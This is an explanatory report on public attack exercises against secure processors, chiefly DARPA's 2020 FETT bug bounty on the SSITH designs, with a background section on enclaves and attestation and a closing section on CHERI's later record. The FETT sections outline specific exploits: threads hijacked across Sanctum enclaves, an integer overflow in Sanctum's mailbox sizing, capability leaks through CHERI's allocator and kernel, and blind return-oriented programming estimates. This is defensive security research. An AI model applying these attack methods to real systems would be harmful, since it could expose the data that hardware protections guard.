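# Bug bounties and hacking competitions against secure processors and hardware designs

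## What a hardware anchor is and how public attack exercises test it

A secure processor has circuits that protect programs and secret data even when other software on the same machine is hostile. Companies and research agencies that design these processors test them in-house, and some also invite outsiders to attack the design for a limited time in return for money or points. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a bug bounty called FETT in 2020. Intel and its university partners have held the Hack@DAC competition since 2018. The results are of interest to anyone who must rely on a chip that somebody else owns.

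A hardware anchor, also called a root of trust, is the chip component whose correct behaviour every later security claim depends on. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), published by the body that writes the internet's technical standards, gives the example of a computer that starts up in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that selects an operating system, and then starts it. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. Measuring a program means computing its hash, a short string of digits that changes if even one bit of the program changes. Nothing measures the read-only code itself, so somebody, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. If an attacker controls that code, none of the later measurements can be trusted.

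Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one party makes, from trustworthiness, a quality of the other system. A hardware anchor is trusted by definition. Because the rest of the system relies on it without verifying it, the anchor must be secure by design, according to the *roots of trust* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute. Whether a particular anchor is trustworthy has to be judged from evidence, including the results of attack exercises.

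### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave is a protected area of a processor that even the operating system should be unable to read or change. In SGX, Intel's version, the processor reserves a region of memory for enclaves, as Costan and Devadas describe in *Intel SGX Explained*. The operating system, which may itself be hostile, copies a program into the region. The processor hashes the program as it loads and accepts no more code by this route once loading has finished. From then on, it blocks access from outside the enclave, whether by the operating system or by a device plugged into the machine.

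Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is or what it is running, which a remote party can check. Suppose a hospital wants a cloud company's computer to process medical images using one particular program, whose hash the hospital knows. The hospital sends the computer a fresh random value. The chip signs that value together with the hash of the program in the enclave, using a secret key that should never leave the hardware. The hospital checks the signature against a certificate in which the manufacturer states that only genuine hardware holds the key, and it compares the hash with the one it expected. If both checks succeed, the hospital sends the decryption key for the images. If the cloud company loads a different program, the hash does not match and the hospital withholds the decryption key.

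In Costan and Devadas's scheme, the chip returns a signature over gᵃ, gᵇ and M, the hash of the enclave's initial contents. The hospital chose gᵃ and the enclave chose gᵇ, which lets both sides compute a shared encryption key, gᵃᵇ, that an eavesdropper cannot compute. Because gᵃ is fresh, an attacker cannot replay an earlier signature. Including gᵇ ties the signature to the enclave at the other end of the encrypted channel, so a hostile program cannot pass on an honest enclave's signature and then receive the images itself.

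All of this depends on the isolation holding and the key staying secret. Costan and Devadas judged that a security-conscious developer could not in good conscience rely on the original SGX for secure remote computation.

Even with flawless hardware, an attestation signature only identifies a program and does not show that the program is trustworthy. To know what a hash stands for, somebody has to read the program's source code, compile it and obtain the same hash. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues attempted this in *They don't care about this* (2026) for 115 applications that run in enclaves or similar protected environments. For 88 of them, the developers had not published the source code, a reference value to compare against, or either one. Of the other 27, the team could reproduce ten, three of them only with information that the developers supplied privately. For the 105 applications that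 the team could not reproduce, 91% of the total, outsiders could not confirm the contents of the program that a valid signature identified.

Nvidia has built attestation into its AI chips. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the design of the H100 chip from patents, open-source drivers and their own experiments. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into fuses on the chip during manufacture, and only one small security processor can read it. That processor signs its reports with another key derived from the identities in the silicon. Gu and colleagues had to infer much of this because the firmware is closed. An Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents assign attestation to different processors on the same chip. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the newer Blackwell generation also signs a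 measurement of the software loaded at launch, in a chain that leads back to the manufacturer.

### When the owner is the adversary

Under an agreement on AI between rival states, a distant inspector would have to trust a chip's report of where it is, what it is used for or how much computation went into a model, even though the chip's owner might want the report to be false. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that existing regulation relies on computing figures that developers report themselves. Proposals for AI verification chips, such as the one by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, would replace those figures with statements signed by the hardware. This helps only if the owner can neither make the chip sign a false statement nor extract its key. An owner with the key could sign any statement on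 an ordinary computer, and it would still pass the inspector's check. The design itself could also expose the key, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists among the difficulties the risk that another party has built in a back door for that purpose. Every such report therefore needs a hardware anchor that resists attack by someone with physical access to it.

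Chip makers do not always promise that much. What they promise depends on their threat model, the list of what they assume an attacker can do, which also determines which attacks count. In the threat model for Nvidia's protected mode, as Gu and colleagues describe it, the attacker may control the operating system, replace the chip's firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware), intercept traffic between the main processor and the AI chip, and pull the card out of its slot. The model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the wiring inside, which Gu and colleagues explain are difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That limit is reasonable for a bank renting computers from a cloud company, but less reassuring when the attacker is a government that owns thousands of the chips and can sacrifice some.

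### From source code to silicon

Once a digital chip's architecture is settled, engineers write the design at register-transfer level (RTL), in a language such as Verilog. The RTL specifies which values move between the chip's storage cells at each tick of the clock and under what conditions. Automated tools then turn the RTL into logic gates and the gates into a physical layout. Most exercises target a system-on-chip (SoC), a single chip that combines processor cores, memory, input and output blocks and often security blocks. The RTL of a real SoC can approach 100,000 lines, and some open-source designs run to millions, according to *When a Patch is Not Enough* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2018). A mistake can be as small as a missing case in a case statement, a wrong if-else condition or flipped bits in a parameter, all of which appear in a list the paper draws from published errata.

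At this stage engineers can fix a flaw by editing the RTL. They search for flaws by reading the RTL, simulating it and proving mathematically that it has certain properties. They can also load the design into an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip that can imitate a new processor before anyone manufactures it. The FPGA is slower than finished silicon but fast enough to run real software, and engineers can reload it each time they correct the RTL. Knowles (2026), in *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI*, reports that the two companies ran tens of trillions of clock cycles of an Nvidia design on FPGAs within days. A finished chip running at one gigahertz would take a little under three hours to run ten trillion cycles. An FPGA reproduces the new chip's logic but not its physical make-up, so it cannot show how the finished product will respond to a disturbed power supply or a probe.

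Repairs become expensive after tape-out, when the designers send the layout to the factory. Engineers test the first chips that come back, and fixing a flaw in the circuits now requires a revised version of the silicon, called a stepping or a spin. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* surveyed 604 participants, 320 of whom worked on manufactured chips rather than FPGAs. Only 5% of the chip respondents reported that their first silicon was good enough for production; Siemens gives the 2024 figure as 14.4%. The survey covers faults of every kind, so it does not measure security, but it shows that errors often survive the checks done before manufacture.

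Once customers have the chip, the maker can change firmware and settings but not circuits. Dessouky and colleagues describe the maker's options then as patching a flaw where possible and otherwise recalling the chip. Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, faced this choice after outsiders broke the protections of its RP2350, a microcontroller (a small, cheap processor for embedding in other devices). Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes four winning attacks. Users can block one by changing a setting and make another less effective by storing their secrets in a different pattern. The other two could be fixed only in a future stepping (a revised version of the chip). A leaked identity key is worse, because no patch can make it secret again.

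### Three kinds of exercise

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. In a bounty on a processor, attackers receive a working target and try to make it do something its designers meant to prevent. In the main example, FETT, DARPA (2020) put experimental processors on FPGAs in Amazon's cloud, where attackers could reach them over the internet while the designs could still be changed. The organisers of a bounty do not know how many flaws the target has, so a small number of reports may mean either that it is secure or that the attackers did not search it thoroughly.

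Competitions like Hack@DAC remove that uncertainty by using a known number of planted flaws. The organisers insert them in the RTL of an open-source SoC and give contestants the source code. They can then calculate a detection rate, the share of planted flaws that a team or tool finds. Kanuparthi and Khattri (2025), in *Raising Awareness of Hardware Security Weaknesses*, explain that the Intel organisers choose the flaws from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of security flaw that has covered hardware since 2020. One planted flaw let malicious software program the reset controller to clear a lock on certain registers, the chip's small storage cells. Start-up firmware sets this lock so that later programs cannot change the registers. However, the detection rate describes the searchers and their tools, and it applies to another chip only to the extent that the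 chip's flaws resemble the planted ones. Contestants may also find native flaws, which were already in the design and which nobody had counted.

Other organisers hand over the physical chip or let contestants buy it. Under the rules in Raspberry Pi's *can you hack our new chip*, each contestant in the RP2350 challenge put a chip into its secure mode and then tried to read a secret from its permanent memory. This allows physical attacks, which require access to the chip or its board, such as disturbing the power supply or tapping the memory connections. All four winning entries used physical attacks. In *Security through Transparency*, the winners' own account, Muench, Cullen and colleagues point out that microcontrollers often serve as the root of trust for larger systems, which makes the result relevant beyond hobby electronics. Kanuparthi and Khattri value such "closed box" contests but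 object that they do little to explain how security flaws arise in a design.

Some newer events cross these boundaries. Texas A&M University, a partner in Hack@DAC, announced the *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* for July 2026, a contest in which AI agents attack chip designs at every level from RTL to physical.

### Five properties of an exercise

Five properties describe any of these events, and the sections that follow use them throughout: target, access, attackers, reward and time.

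The target is the thing under attack: source code, an emulated processor or a manufactured chip, with or without planted flaws. Access covers what the attackers may see and do, the documents and tools they receive, and the limits the threat model sets. For example, Dessouky and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read the RTL and run an ordinary program on the chip, and they excluded flaws that can be exploited only with physical access to the device. A design that does well under those terms may still be vulnerable to physical attacks.

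The number of attackers, what they know and who admits them also matter. DARPA admitted vetted members of a commercial security firm's network and newcomers who qualified through a preliminary contest, whereas Raspberry Pi let anyone try. Rewards influence what attackers look for. At Hack@DAC, according to Kanuparthi and Khattri, judges give more points for new search tools when the host is a design conference and more for working exploits when it is a security conference, so equally able teams can produce different work on the same design.

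The length of an attack challenge can change its result. Raspberry Pi first offered $10,000 for a successful attack within a month, and nobody claimed it. The company then doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year, and it received four valid attacks. Because the prize and the deadline changed together, the outcome does not show which made the difference. But if the challenge had closed on its original date, the public record would have included no successful attack on the chip.

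## How DARPA's FETT bug bounty was run

FETT (Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering) tested processors from a research programme called System Security Integration Through Hardware and Firmware (SSITH). DARPA started SSITH in 2017 to get away from "patch and pray", in which software makers fix one flaw at a time and hope attackers have not already found the next.

A common flaw of this kind is the buffer overflow. Suppose a program sets aside 20 bytes of memory for a name and copies in whatever the user types without checking its length. A longer entry spills into the neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the instruction the program should run next. An attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can replace that address and make the processor run something else. The usual remedy is to correct the program, but the SSITH teams tried to build processors on which the attack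 would fail even if the flaw remained.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks*, Keith Rebello, who managed both SSITH and FETT at DARPA, named seven classes of weakness for the hardware to address. They are buffer errors, privilege escalation (a program gaining rights it should not have), resource management errors (such as using memory after giving it up), information leakage, numeric errors (such as a sum too large for its storage space), code injection, and cryptographic attacks. DARPA was concerned with attackers who exploit these weaknesses through software, and from the beginning the programme did not aim to address physical attacks on a chip.

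### The four defences

Four teams entered their designs in FETT. Draper, an engineering company, was not among them, although it had won an SSITH contract of up to $9.8 million for its own secure processor.

Lockheed Martin's HARD (Hardware Architecture Resilience by Design) adds circuits beside the main processor that compare its stream of instructions with expected patterns and flag attempted attacks. The main processor needs no major changes, so designers can attach HARD to processors of any architecture and choose how many circuits to include, according to DARPA (2021).

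Sanctum, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), runs sensitive programs in enclaves. A small piece of privileged software, the security monitor, sets up the enclaves and keeps other code on the same hardware from interfering with them. Of the four defences, Sanctum comes closest to the hardware anchor that attestation needs, because it has to protect a program from the machine's operating system.

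CHERI, from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, replaces ordinary pointers, which hold only a memory address, with capabilities. A capability also records how far the program may reach from that address and what it may do there. In the example of the name, the processor would stop the copying at the twentieth byte.

The University of Michigan's Morpheus encrypts a program's instructions and the pointers to them. An attacker can still overwrite a pointer but cannot work out which encrypted value would lead to the desired instruction. Morpheus also changes its encryption keys, which makes anything an attacker has learned about the old values useless.

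When FETT launched, DARPA (2020) said Morpheus reshuffled key parts of its code and data 20 times per second, and after the event the University of Michigan repeated in *MORPHEUS vs. Everybody* (2021) that the changes came dozens of times per second. But according to *Morpheus II*, by Harris, Verma and colleagues, the processor that people attacked changed keys only when it started up or restarted, or after a fault such as an attempt to use forbidden memory. It also left pointers to data unencrypted. The design team had tried the fuller version in simulation, then simplified it so that a small academic group could build it and it would run at full speed. FETT's results for Morpheus therefore apply to the simplified version.

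Each design came with a demonstration application, and DARPA filled the databases with invented records. The launch line-up was as follows.

| Defence | Emulated processor | Operating system | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARD | 32-bit microcontroller | FreeRTOS | Software updater for an internet-connected device |
| HARD | 64-bit processor | Debian Linux | Voter registration database |
| Sanctum | 64-bit processor | Linux | Enclaves guarding encryption keys and a password manager |
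| CHERI | 64-bit processor | FreeBSD | Voter registration database |
| Morpheus | 32-bit microcontroller | FreeRTOS | Medical database with COVID-19 records |

None of these applications involved a chip proving something about itself to a remote inspector. Sanctum's enclaves protected secrets that such a proof would also depend on, but the attackers' task was to access the enclave's contents.

### From a chip design to a target in the cloud

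All the targets used RISC-V, an open instruction set (the commands a processor can carry out) that anyone may build a processor around. DARPA supplied baseline designs without special protection, and the teams added their defences to cores that would run on FPGAs.

Galois, a computer science research company, built the platform that made these designs available over the internet. It already had a DARPA contract, worth up to $4.5 million in its first phase, to develop ways to measure how well SSITH hardware worked. For FETT, Galois adapted FireSim, an existing tool for emulating processors on FPGAs in the cloud. According to Harris and colleagues, researchers attacked a target by starting a machine in Amazon's F1 service, which rents out servers with FPGAs, and the machine started with the protected processor already in place. Researchers could crash their own copy and start another without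 affecting anyone else.

The emulated processors were slow. The baseline system for the Michigan target ran at 50 megahertz, a twentieth of the speed of a one-gigahertz chip, and took 13.6 seconds to restart after a crash. That delay hinders attacks that rely on repeated guessing, because the attacker must wait for a restart after every wrong guess that crashes the program. A faster manufactured chip would presumably restart sooner.

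### Getting in

DARPA ran the bounty with the Defense Digital Service, a technology unit of the Department of Defense, and Synack, a security company whose vetted freelance hackers are called the Synack Red Team. Existing members could take part if they met the skill requirements. Everyone else had to go through a capture-the-flag contest, in which entrants solve hacking puzzles to retrieve hidden text. DARPA scheduled the contest for 15–29 June 2020. CyberScoop's *DARPA invites hackers to break hardware to make it more secure* described it as a tryout to weed out less talented hackers, and noted that bounties are much rarer for hardware than for software.

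More than 500 people registered for the contest, and the 24 who passed got a fast track into the Red Team, though they still had to clear legal checks. Even if all 24 took part in the bounty, they made up only about 4% of participants, so the great majority were people Synack had already recruited for its ordinary work. Rebello had hoped to attract experts in reverse-engineering hardware, but DARPA's figures don't show how many participants had that background.

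### What the attackers had to do

According to Harris and colleagues, each team had to provide an application with known security flaws, because SSITH was meant to protect flawed software. Each team also had to provide a build environment so that attackers could compile and study their own programs. The teams also wrote mission lists, which were step-by-step guides to attack scenarios graded from easy to hard.

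The mission on the Michigan target was to alter or steal patient data. Attackers knew the whole software stack (the operating system, device drivers and database program), including its flaws. They also had the tools for producing encrypted Morpheus programs, but with a different key from the target's, and they did not receive the exact program file the target was running. They could send requests to the database's web server but could not connect to the debugging ports.

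These arrangements gave the designers considerable influence over their own test. Each team chose the application and wrote the missions, so the missions reflected the attacks the team had thought of. An attacker might also fail on a particular application for reasons unrelated to the processor, for example because a flaw is hard to reach through a web form.

DARPA therefore added an open challenge. Participants could write any vulnerable program they liked and attack it, provided that the exploit contradicted a security claim made for the processor. For example, if CHERI is supposed to keep every program within the memory it has permission to use, even a contrived program that gets past that limit disproves the claim. According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), most of the bug reports came from the open challenge, not from the applications the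 organisers supplied.

Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top of DARPA’s hardware bug bounty* is one participant's account of this work. The participant got in through the June contest, had access by August, and began by reading the open-source code of Sanctum and CHERI. On Sanctum, the participant wrote a module for the operating system's kernel and used it to send commands to the security monitor. The rules allowed this because Sanctum is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the operating system.

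A Sanctum attacker thus started with far more control over the machine than someone sending web requests to the Morpheus database. Harris and colleagues mention only one way to succeed against Morpheus, which was to break into that database. Because of these differences, the number of successful attacks on each design is a poor guide to which is most secure.

Participants reported their findings through Synack's disclosure process. The design teams could repair a flaw during the bounty, and attackers then checked whether the repair worked. In the participant's account, MIT and the CHERI team responded quickly and often sent patches to try. But the rules did not let the designers question attackers who were making no progress. Harris and colleagues regretted this because they had to guess which of their protections had stopped the attackers.

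### What the attackers could not touch

The rules in DARPA's *FETT BUG BOUNTY* invited participants to attack the software layer running on the processors. Nobody received a chip, and the SSITH teams did not expect to make one until the programme's final phase. Physical attacks are impossible over the internet, and physically attacking an FPGA would have revealed little about the finished chip.

The Michigan team's threat model excluded more attacks than DARPA's general rules did. It ruled out fault injection (disturbing a chip so that it makes an error the attacker can exploit), changes to the start-up sequence, and tampering with the random number generator that supplies the keys. A chip's owner who wanted to falsify its reports could try all three. Harris and colleagues expect their encryption to protect against cold-boot attacks, in which someone cuts the power and reads what remains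 in the memory chips. FETT could not test this because its attackers had no memory chips to remove.

### People, processors and dates

Published figures for participation in FETT differ, partly because they count different things. DARPA's results statement of January 2021 gives more than 580 researchers and more than 13,000 hours, or about 22 hours each, while its FETT website gives nearly 600 people. The figure of "over 500" in accounts of Morpheus refers only to that target, which Harris and colleagues say 535 researchers tried to break. Route Fifty's *DARPA hardware-based security holding up against white-hat hackers* (2020) quotes DARPA's acting director, Peter Highnam, as saying in July that the programme had received 500 entries. He probably meant registrations for the qualifying contest, which had just ended with a similar total.

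If 535 people attacked Morpheus, more than nine in ten participants spent at least some time on it. DARPA's results statement does not break down the hours by target, so they could have given it anything from a quick look to weeks of work.

Sources also differ on the number of targets. DARPA announced five at the launch, listed in the table above, and planned to add three more. Harris and colleagues report seven, Morpheus II and six others. IEEE Spectrum's *Morpheus Turns a CPU Into a Rubik's Cube to Defeat Hackers* refers to five processors, which matches the launch list. Seven is the most credible total because it comes from a participating team writing after the event. If it is correct, one of the planned additions never appeared.

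DARPA's much larger figure, "more than 980 SSITH processors", most likely counts the emulated machines that attackers started in Amazon's cloud, each of which loaded a fresh copy of one of the targets. This is an inference from how the platform worked, and DARPA has not confirmed it. The figure cannot refer to different designs, and if the inference is right, it measures how often people used the platform.

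DARPA opened the bounty in mid-July 2020 and planned to close it in September, but its results statement gives the dates as July to October. The University of Michigan's dates of June to August seem to include the qualifying contest and leave out the end. Three months was long for Synack, since most of its engagements last two weeks or run all year. Rebello wanted to give people time to understand unfamiliar hardware. On 18 August, about halfway through according to Route Fifty, Rebello told a conference that nobody had yet broken the defences. All ten of the flaws that DARPA eventually accepted became public after that, so a two-week bounty might well have ended without finding any.

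### Pay

DARPA promised cash for valid flaws but did not publish a price list. Harris and colleagues report that payments rose with the difficulty of the mission. They add that DARPA never disclosed what it paid out, but stated publicly that bounties went up to at least $50,000. It is unclear whether anyone received that much, and the University of Michigan's description of "tens of thousands of dollars" does not resolve the question. Highnam thought the money mattered less than the "fame and glory".

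### After the bounty

DARPA (2021) released the FETT platform as open-source software in June 2021. The release included the system for managing emulated processors in the cloud, the interface that attackers had used, and tools for measuring a design's speed, power use, size and security. DARPA also included a simplified emulation of a car's electronics, built outside FETT, with steering, brakes and an entertainment system. It published all of this under the name *BESSPIN*, a Galois-led project that aimed to let designers use measurements to weigh security against speed and cost. Rebello hoped that the tools would become a common benchmark for secure processors.

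The release included the baseline RISC-V designs but not the protected versions that people had attacked. Another organisation could use it to set up a similar bounty, but would have to bring its own secure processor or obtain one from the original teams. Rebello had told The Daily Swig that the platform could be used for future evaluations (*DARPA bug bounty helped strengthen research agency's security defenses*). DARPA and Galois demonstrated the car emulation, without a contest, at a DARPA conference later that year, as listed in DARPA's *2021 Summit Agenda* (2021). It is unclear whether any government has since used the platform for another public attack exercise.

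SSITH then moved towards manufactured chips. Three of the teams had already adapted their defences to the widely used Arm processors by the time IEEE Spectrum reported on the results. In October 2021 DARPA announced that Lockheed Martin would spend the next two years putting HARD into a manufactured chip with two Arm cores. The announcement included no plan for outsiders to attack the chip.

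## What the FETT attackers found and what they left unbroken

FETT's participants found ten valid flaws, seven rated critical and three rated high on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard severity scale. According to DARPA, most of the critical flaws arose where the new hardware, its firmware and the operating system interact. The agency took this as a reason to design and verify the three together.

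DARPA reported in its January 2021 results statement that, during the event, the design teams patched four flaws and the attackers rechecked them, but its FETT website gives the number as three. The teams were to deal with the remaining flaws in SSITH's final phase or outside the funded programme.

Neither page lists the ten flaws or gives a number for each design. Harris and colleagues report that none were in Morpheus, which leaves HARD, Sanctum and CHERI. Synack published the fullest description of individual flaws, a first-person account. Its author, listed on Synack's *Malcolm Stagg* page, reports four flaws in Sanctum and two in CHERI. If DARPA accepted all of them and counted each one once, Stagg found six of the ten. But DARPA may have counted one of the CHERI flaws more than once, because it affected three separate operating system functions.

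### Breaking into Sanctum's enclaves

Sanctum's security monitor builds an enclave in steps. It locks a region of memory, decrypts and loads the program, and sets the program's start address. Cryptographic signatures cover each step, and an enclave built in the wrong order fails to run.

Stagg read the monitor's code and found that these safeguards failed when two enclaves existed at once. The monitor checked an enclave's signature but did not stop a thread (a running sequence of instructions) that belonged to one enclave from running inside another. Stagg set up one enclave properly and a second only to supply a thread he controlled. He ran that thread inside the first enclave, and it copied out the decrypted contents.

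FETT involved no remote attestation, but a remote check would presumably have succeeded even while the attacker read the images. A hospital that sends images to an enclave relies on the hash of the program inside it, and that hash covers only what the monitor loaded at the start, not what runs there later. Stagg's first enclave contained the correct program, and its signature was valid. DARPA's Rebello gave IEEE Spectrum a similar example, which may have been the same attack, in which a participant stole a password manager from an enclave by attacking the monitoring firmware.

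The other Sanctum flaw that Stagg describes in detail was an integer overflow. Enclaves exchange messages through mailboxes, and the monitor calculates an enclave's memory from the number of mailboxes it asks for. A 64-bit processor normally handles whole numbers up to about 18 quintillion, and larger results wrap round to start again from zero. Stagg asked for about a quintillion mailboxes, enough to push the total past the limit. The monitor created a tiny enclave but accepted messages for mailboxes far outside it, so a message could overwrite memory that belonged to something else.

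His first attempt crashed the machine. A second bug in the monitor had replaced his message with some of the monitor's own working data, so he could choose where to write but not what. He spent hours looking for a place where writing that data would be useful, and even then he had to guess one byte out of 256 possible values. The finished attack left behind a thread that outlived its enclave and could run inside a new one, again with access to the decrypted contents. The second bug had accidentally made the first harder to exploit, and a less persistent attacker might have stopped at the crash and reported nothing.

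Numeric errors are among the seven classes of weakness that SSITH set out to address, and this one was in the firmware that enforces Sanctum's protection. Most of Stagg's later Sanctum findings concerned the order in which the monitor applied its memory protections. As he describes them, the attacks exploited the monitor's code rather than a mistake in the circuits, so MIT could fix the flaws without making a new chip. But anyone who used Sanctum as a hardware basis for trust would depend on the monitor as much as on the chip, and a patch would not protect a key that an attacker had already copied.

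### Two ways round CHERI's limits

On CHERI, Stagg first studied the processor's definition and the compiler, with little success. He then turned to the memory allocator, the software that gives programs blocks of memory.

The allocator holds capabilities for large regions and cuts smaller ones from them, so that each program can reach only its own blocks. It also stores bookkeeping data, which can include the large capabilities, at the start of a block. When a program asked to enlarge a block, the allocator sometimes extended it into an unused neighbour. It erased the neighbour's contents first but missed the 64 bytes of bookkeeping, so the enlarged block could contain a capability for a far larger region. Stagg wrote a deliberately careless program to demonstrate this and used the leaked capability to overwrite neighbouring blocks. The processor allowed the writes because the capability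 was valid.

He found the second flaw, in the kernel, around the final week of the event. To read a file or send data, a program calls the kernel and supplies a buffer and a length. One kernel function did not check the request against the limits in the buffer's capability. An attacker could give a length greater than the buffer's size and make the kernel overflow the buffer, which the processor would have blocked if the program had tried it directly. Three operating system features used this function: background input and output, pipes that carry a program's output elsewhere, and a tool for capturing network traffic.

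In both cases the processor enforced the capabilities it received, but software had either granted too much access or failed to check a request. Stagg's failure to break the processor itself is only modest evidence for CHERI's hardware, because it comes from one person who was also attacking another design.

### The clean result on Morpheus

Morpheus was the second most attacked target in FETT, yet Harris and colleagues report that none of the 535 researchers who tried broke in or found an exploitable flaw. The attackers had only a web interface, and physical attacks were not allowed.

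DARPA's published results include no comparison with the same database on an unprotected processor, so it is hard to tell how much Morpheus contributed to the outcome. Todd Austin, who led the Michigan team, told IEEE Spectrum that without Morpheus it would have been "quite trivial to get in". The team's own estimate for one well-known technique, blind return-oriented programming, suggests that an attack would take longer than that implies. In return-oriented programming, an attacker who cannot insert new code combines fragments of the program's existing code, known as gadgets. In the blind version, the attacker has no copy of the program and finds the gadgets by trial and error.

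Harris and colleagues estimated that finding one gadget on the unprotected processor would take about 57,500 tries. Each failed try took 14.89 seconds, 13.6 of which were spent restarting the slow emulated machine. At that rate, finding a single gadget would take almost ten days, and the attack needs several. Other techniques may have been quicker.

With Morpheus switched on, the attacker has to guess an encrypted 32-bit address. The key changes after every crash, so a wrong guess doesn't narrow the search, and the expected number of tries is 2³², or about 4.3 billion. At 14.89 seconds per try, finding one gadget would take roughly 2,000 years. If the chip ran and restarted twenty times faster, it would take about a century. A crash during the search for a second gadget would also make the first one useless. If the calculation is right, Morpheus is very strong against this kind of attack.

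It is much weaker against attacks that do not need a code address. Harris and colleagues also ran six small tests directly on the processor, each representing a different class of weakness.

| Class of weakness | What the test exploited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer errors | An overflow that replaces a return address | Stopped |
| Privilege escalation | A password stored in recoverable form | Succeeded |
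| Resource management | Memory used after the program had released it | Stopped |
| Code injection | Code supplied by the attacker | Stopped |
| Information leakage | An error message that reveals a data address | Succeeded |
| Numeric errors | An integer overflow | Stopped |

Both successful attacks exploited the fact that the tested version encrypted code and pointers to code, but not data or pointers to data. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that this also leaves room for data-oriented programming, in which an attacker manipulates a program's data without needing to inject code or forge code pointers. The missing encryption was a serious gap for a medical database because patient records are data.

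Sources also differ on what counted as a win. According to the paper, attackers had to alter or steal patient data, but Austin told IEEE Spectrum that they had to inject code into the machine. Slides on the same work, also by Harris and colleagues, mention a "high-value payout" created towards the end of the bounty for anyone who could get from the database software to running their own code. That prize would have encouraged the kind of attack that Morpheus was built to stop.

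The publicity described a stronger processor than the one people attacked. The University of Michigan's article *DARPA pitted 500+ hackers against this computer chip. The chip won* called the chip "unhackable". IEEE Spectrum attributed the whole bounty's 580 researchers and 13,000 hours to Morpheus. It also quoted Austin saying the machine changes every few hundred milliseconds, but the tested version changed its keys only when it started, restarted or hit a fault.

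Attackers can learn about a program from side channels, which are indirect clues such as how long an operation takes. Austin said in the interview that if a processor encrypted its pointers only once, a really skilled attacker could work out everything within hours. Frequent key changes are meant to make those clues useless before then, but an attacker who gathered clues from the tested version without causing a fault would have had no such time limit. Harris and colleagues reply that their processor decrypts code and code pointers only inside its pipeline, the circuits that carry out instructions, and always takes the same time to do it, which should leave few clues. FETT provides little evidence about who is right, since it is hard to measure a processor's timing through a web interface.

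Austin avoids the word "unhackable". "I think it is hackable," he told IEEE Spectrum, adding that it was very hard to hack.

### DARPA's reading of the result

DARPA announced that FETT had proved the value of the SSITH designs, and its later summary page, *FETT*, calls their effectiveness "validated". Because most of the bug reports came from the open challenge rather than the supplied applications, Rebello concluded that the hardware was effective against common kinds of software attack.

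That is a reasonable conclusion about an attacker who comes in over a network and has to take the software as it is. But an owner who wants to falsify a chip's reports can install any program and, on a machine like Sanctum, replace the operating system. The open challenge gave participants similar freedom, and they used it to break security claims the designers had made. For someone who needs the chip to resist its owner, the share of bug reports that came from the open challenge is a reason for concern.

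The small total is also less reassuring given who found the flaws. If Stagg's six are among the ten, one participant out of more than 580 found over half of them. He was a newcomer who entered through the qualifying contest, so without that contest DARPA might have announced only four flaws and an even better result. He was still finding flaws shortly before the event ended. By contrast, Synack's *From DARPA to Black Hat* says that he spent nearly three years on the research he was to present at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. A government determined to break one chip could pay several people of his ability to work for that long.

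### How CHERI has fared since

Of the FETT designs, CHERI has the most extensive later record, partly because Arm built it into a prototype processor called Morello. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) describes a year-long evaluation for which 15 teams from industry and academia each received a Morello board, and presents it as a step towards the long-term evidence that suppliers want before they invest.

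One of the fairest tests of CHERI came about by chance. The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in AI bug-finding, added 14 memory flaws to nginx, a widely used web server. They did not know about CHERI, and the CHERI team had already adapted nginx without knowing about the contest. *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI* (Davis, 2026) reports that one flaw did not apply to the operating system in use and that CHERI mitigated the other 13. The team tried to exploit the flaws on both CHERI and an ordinary Arm system, which is a harder test than replaying an existing attack.

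For three of the 13, however, the processor did not stop the program at the moment of the error. All three were use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. CHERI handles these through revocation, in which the system quarantines the released memory, then finds and cancels the old capabilities that point to it before reusing the memory. The old capabilities still work until they are cancelled. The researcher who blogs as roundofthree points out that some flaws might be exploitable in that interval, so each one needs its own analysis. Davis notes that some information could still leak in one of the three cases.

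CHERI also performed well against a flaw that a large language model had found in the FreeBSD kernel. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) describes how the flaw lets a remote attacker overflow a buffer and take control of an ordinary machine. A Cambridge researcher used published exploits to reproduce the first step of the attack on CheriBSD, the version of FreeBSD adapted for CHERI. The processor detected the overflow before it could corrupt memory, and the kernel crashed, so an attacker could use the flaw to knock the machine offline but not to take it over. The test covered only one flaw, of the type CHERI was designed to stop, and Davis works on bringing CHERI to FreeBSD.

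A broader sample gives more mixed results. In *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues classified 439 known vulnerabilities in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels by hand, with at least two people examining each one. They judged that CHERI would block 61% of them if the kernel had revocation. CheriBSD offers revocation to ordinary programs but not yet inside the kernel, where memory is reused so quickly that the searches revocation requires might slow the machine too much. Without revocation, the figure falls to 35%, because CHERI would no longer block 113 use-after-free flaws.

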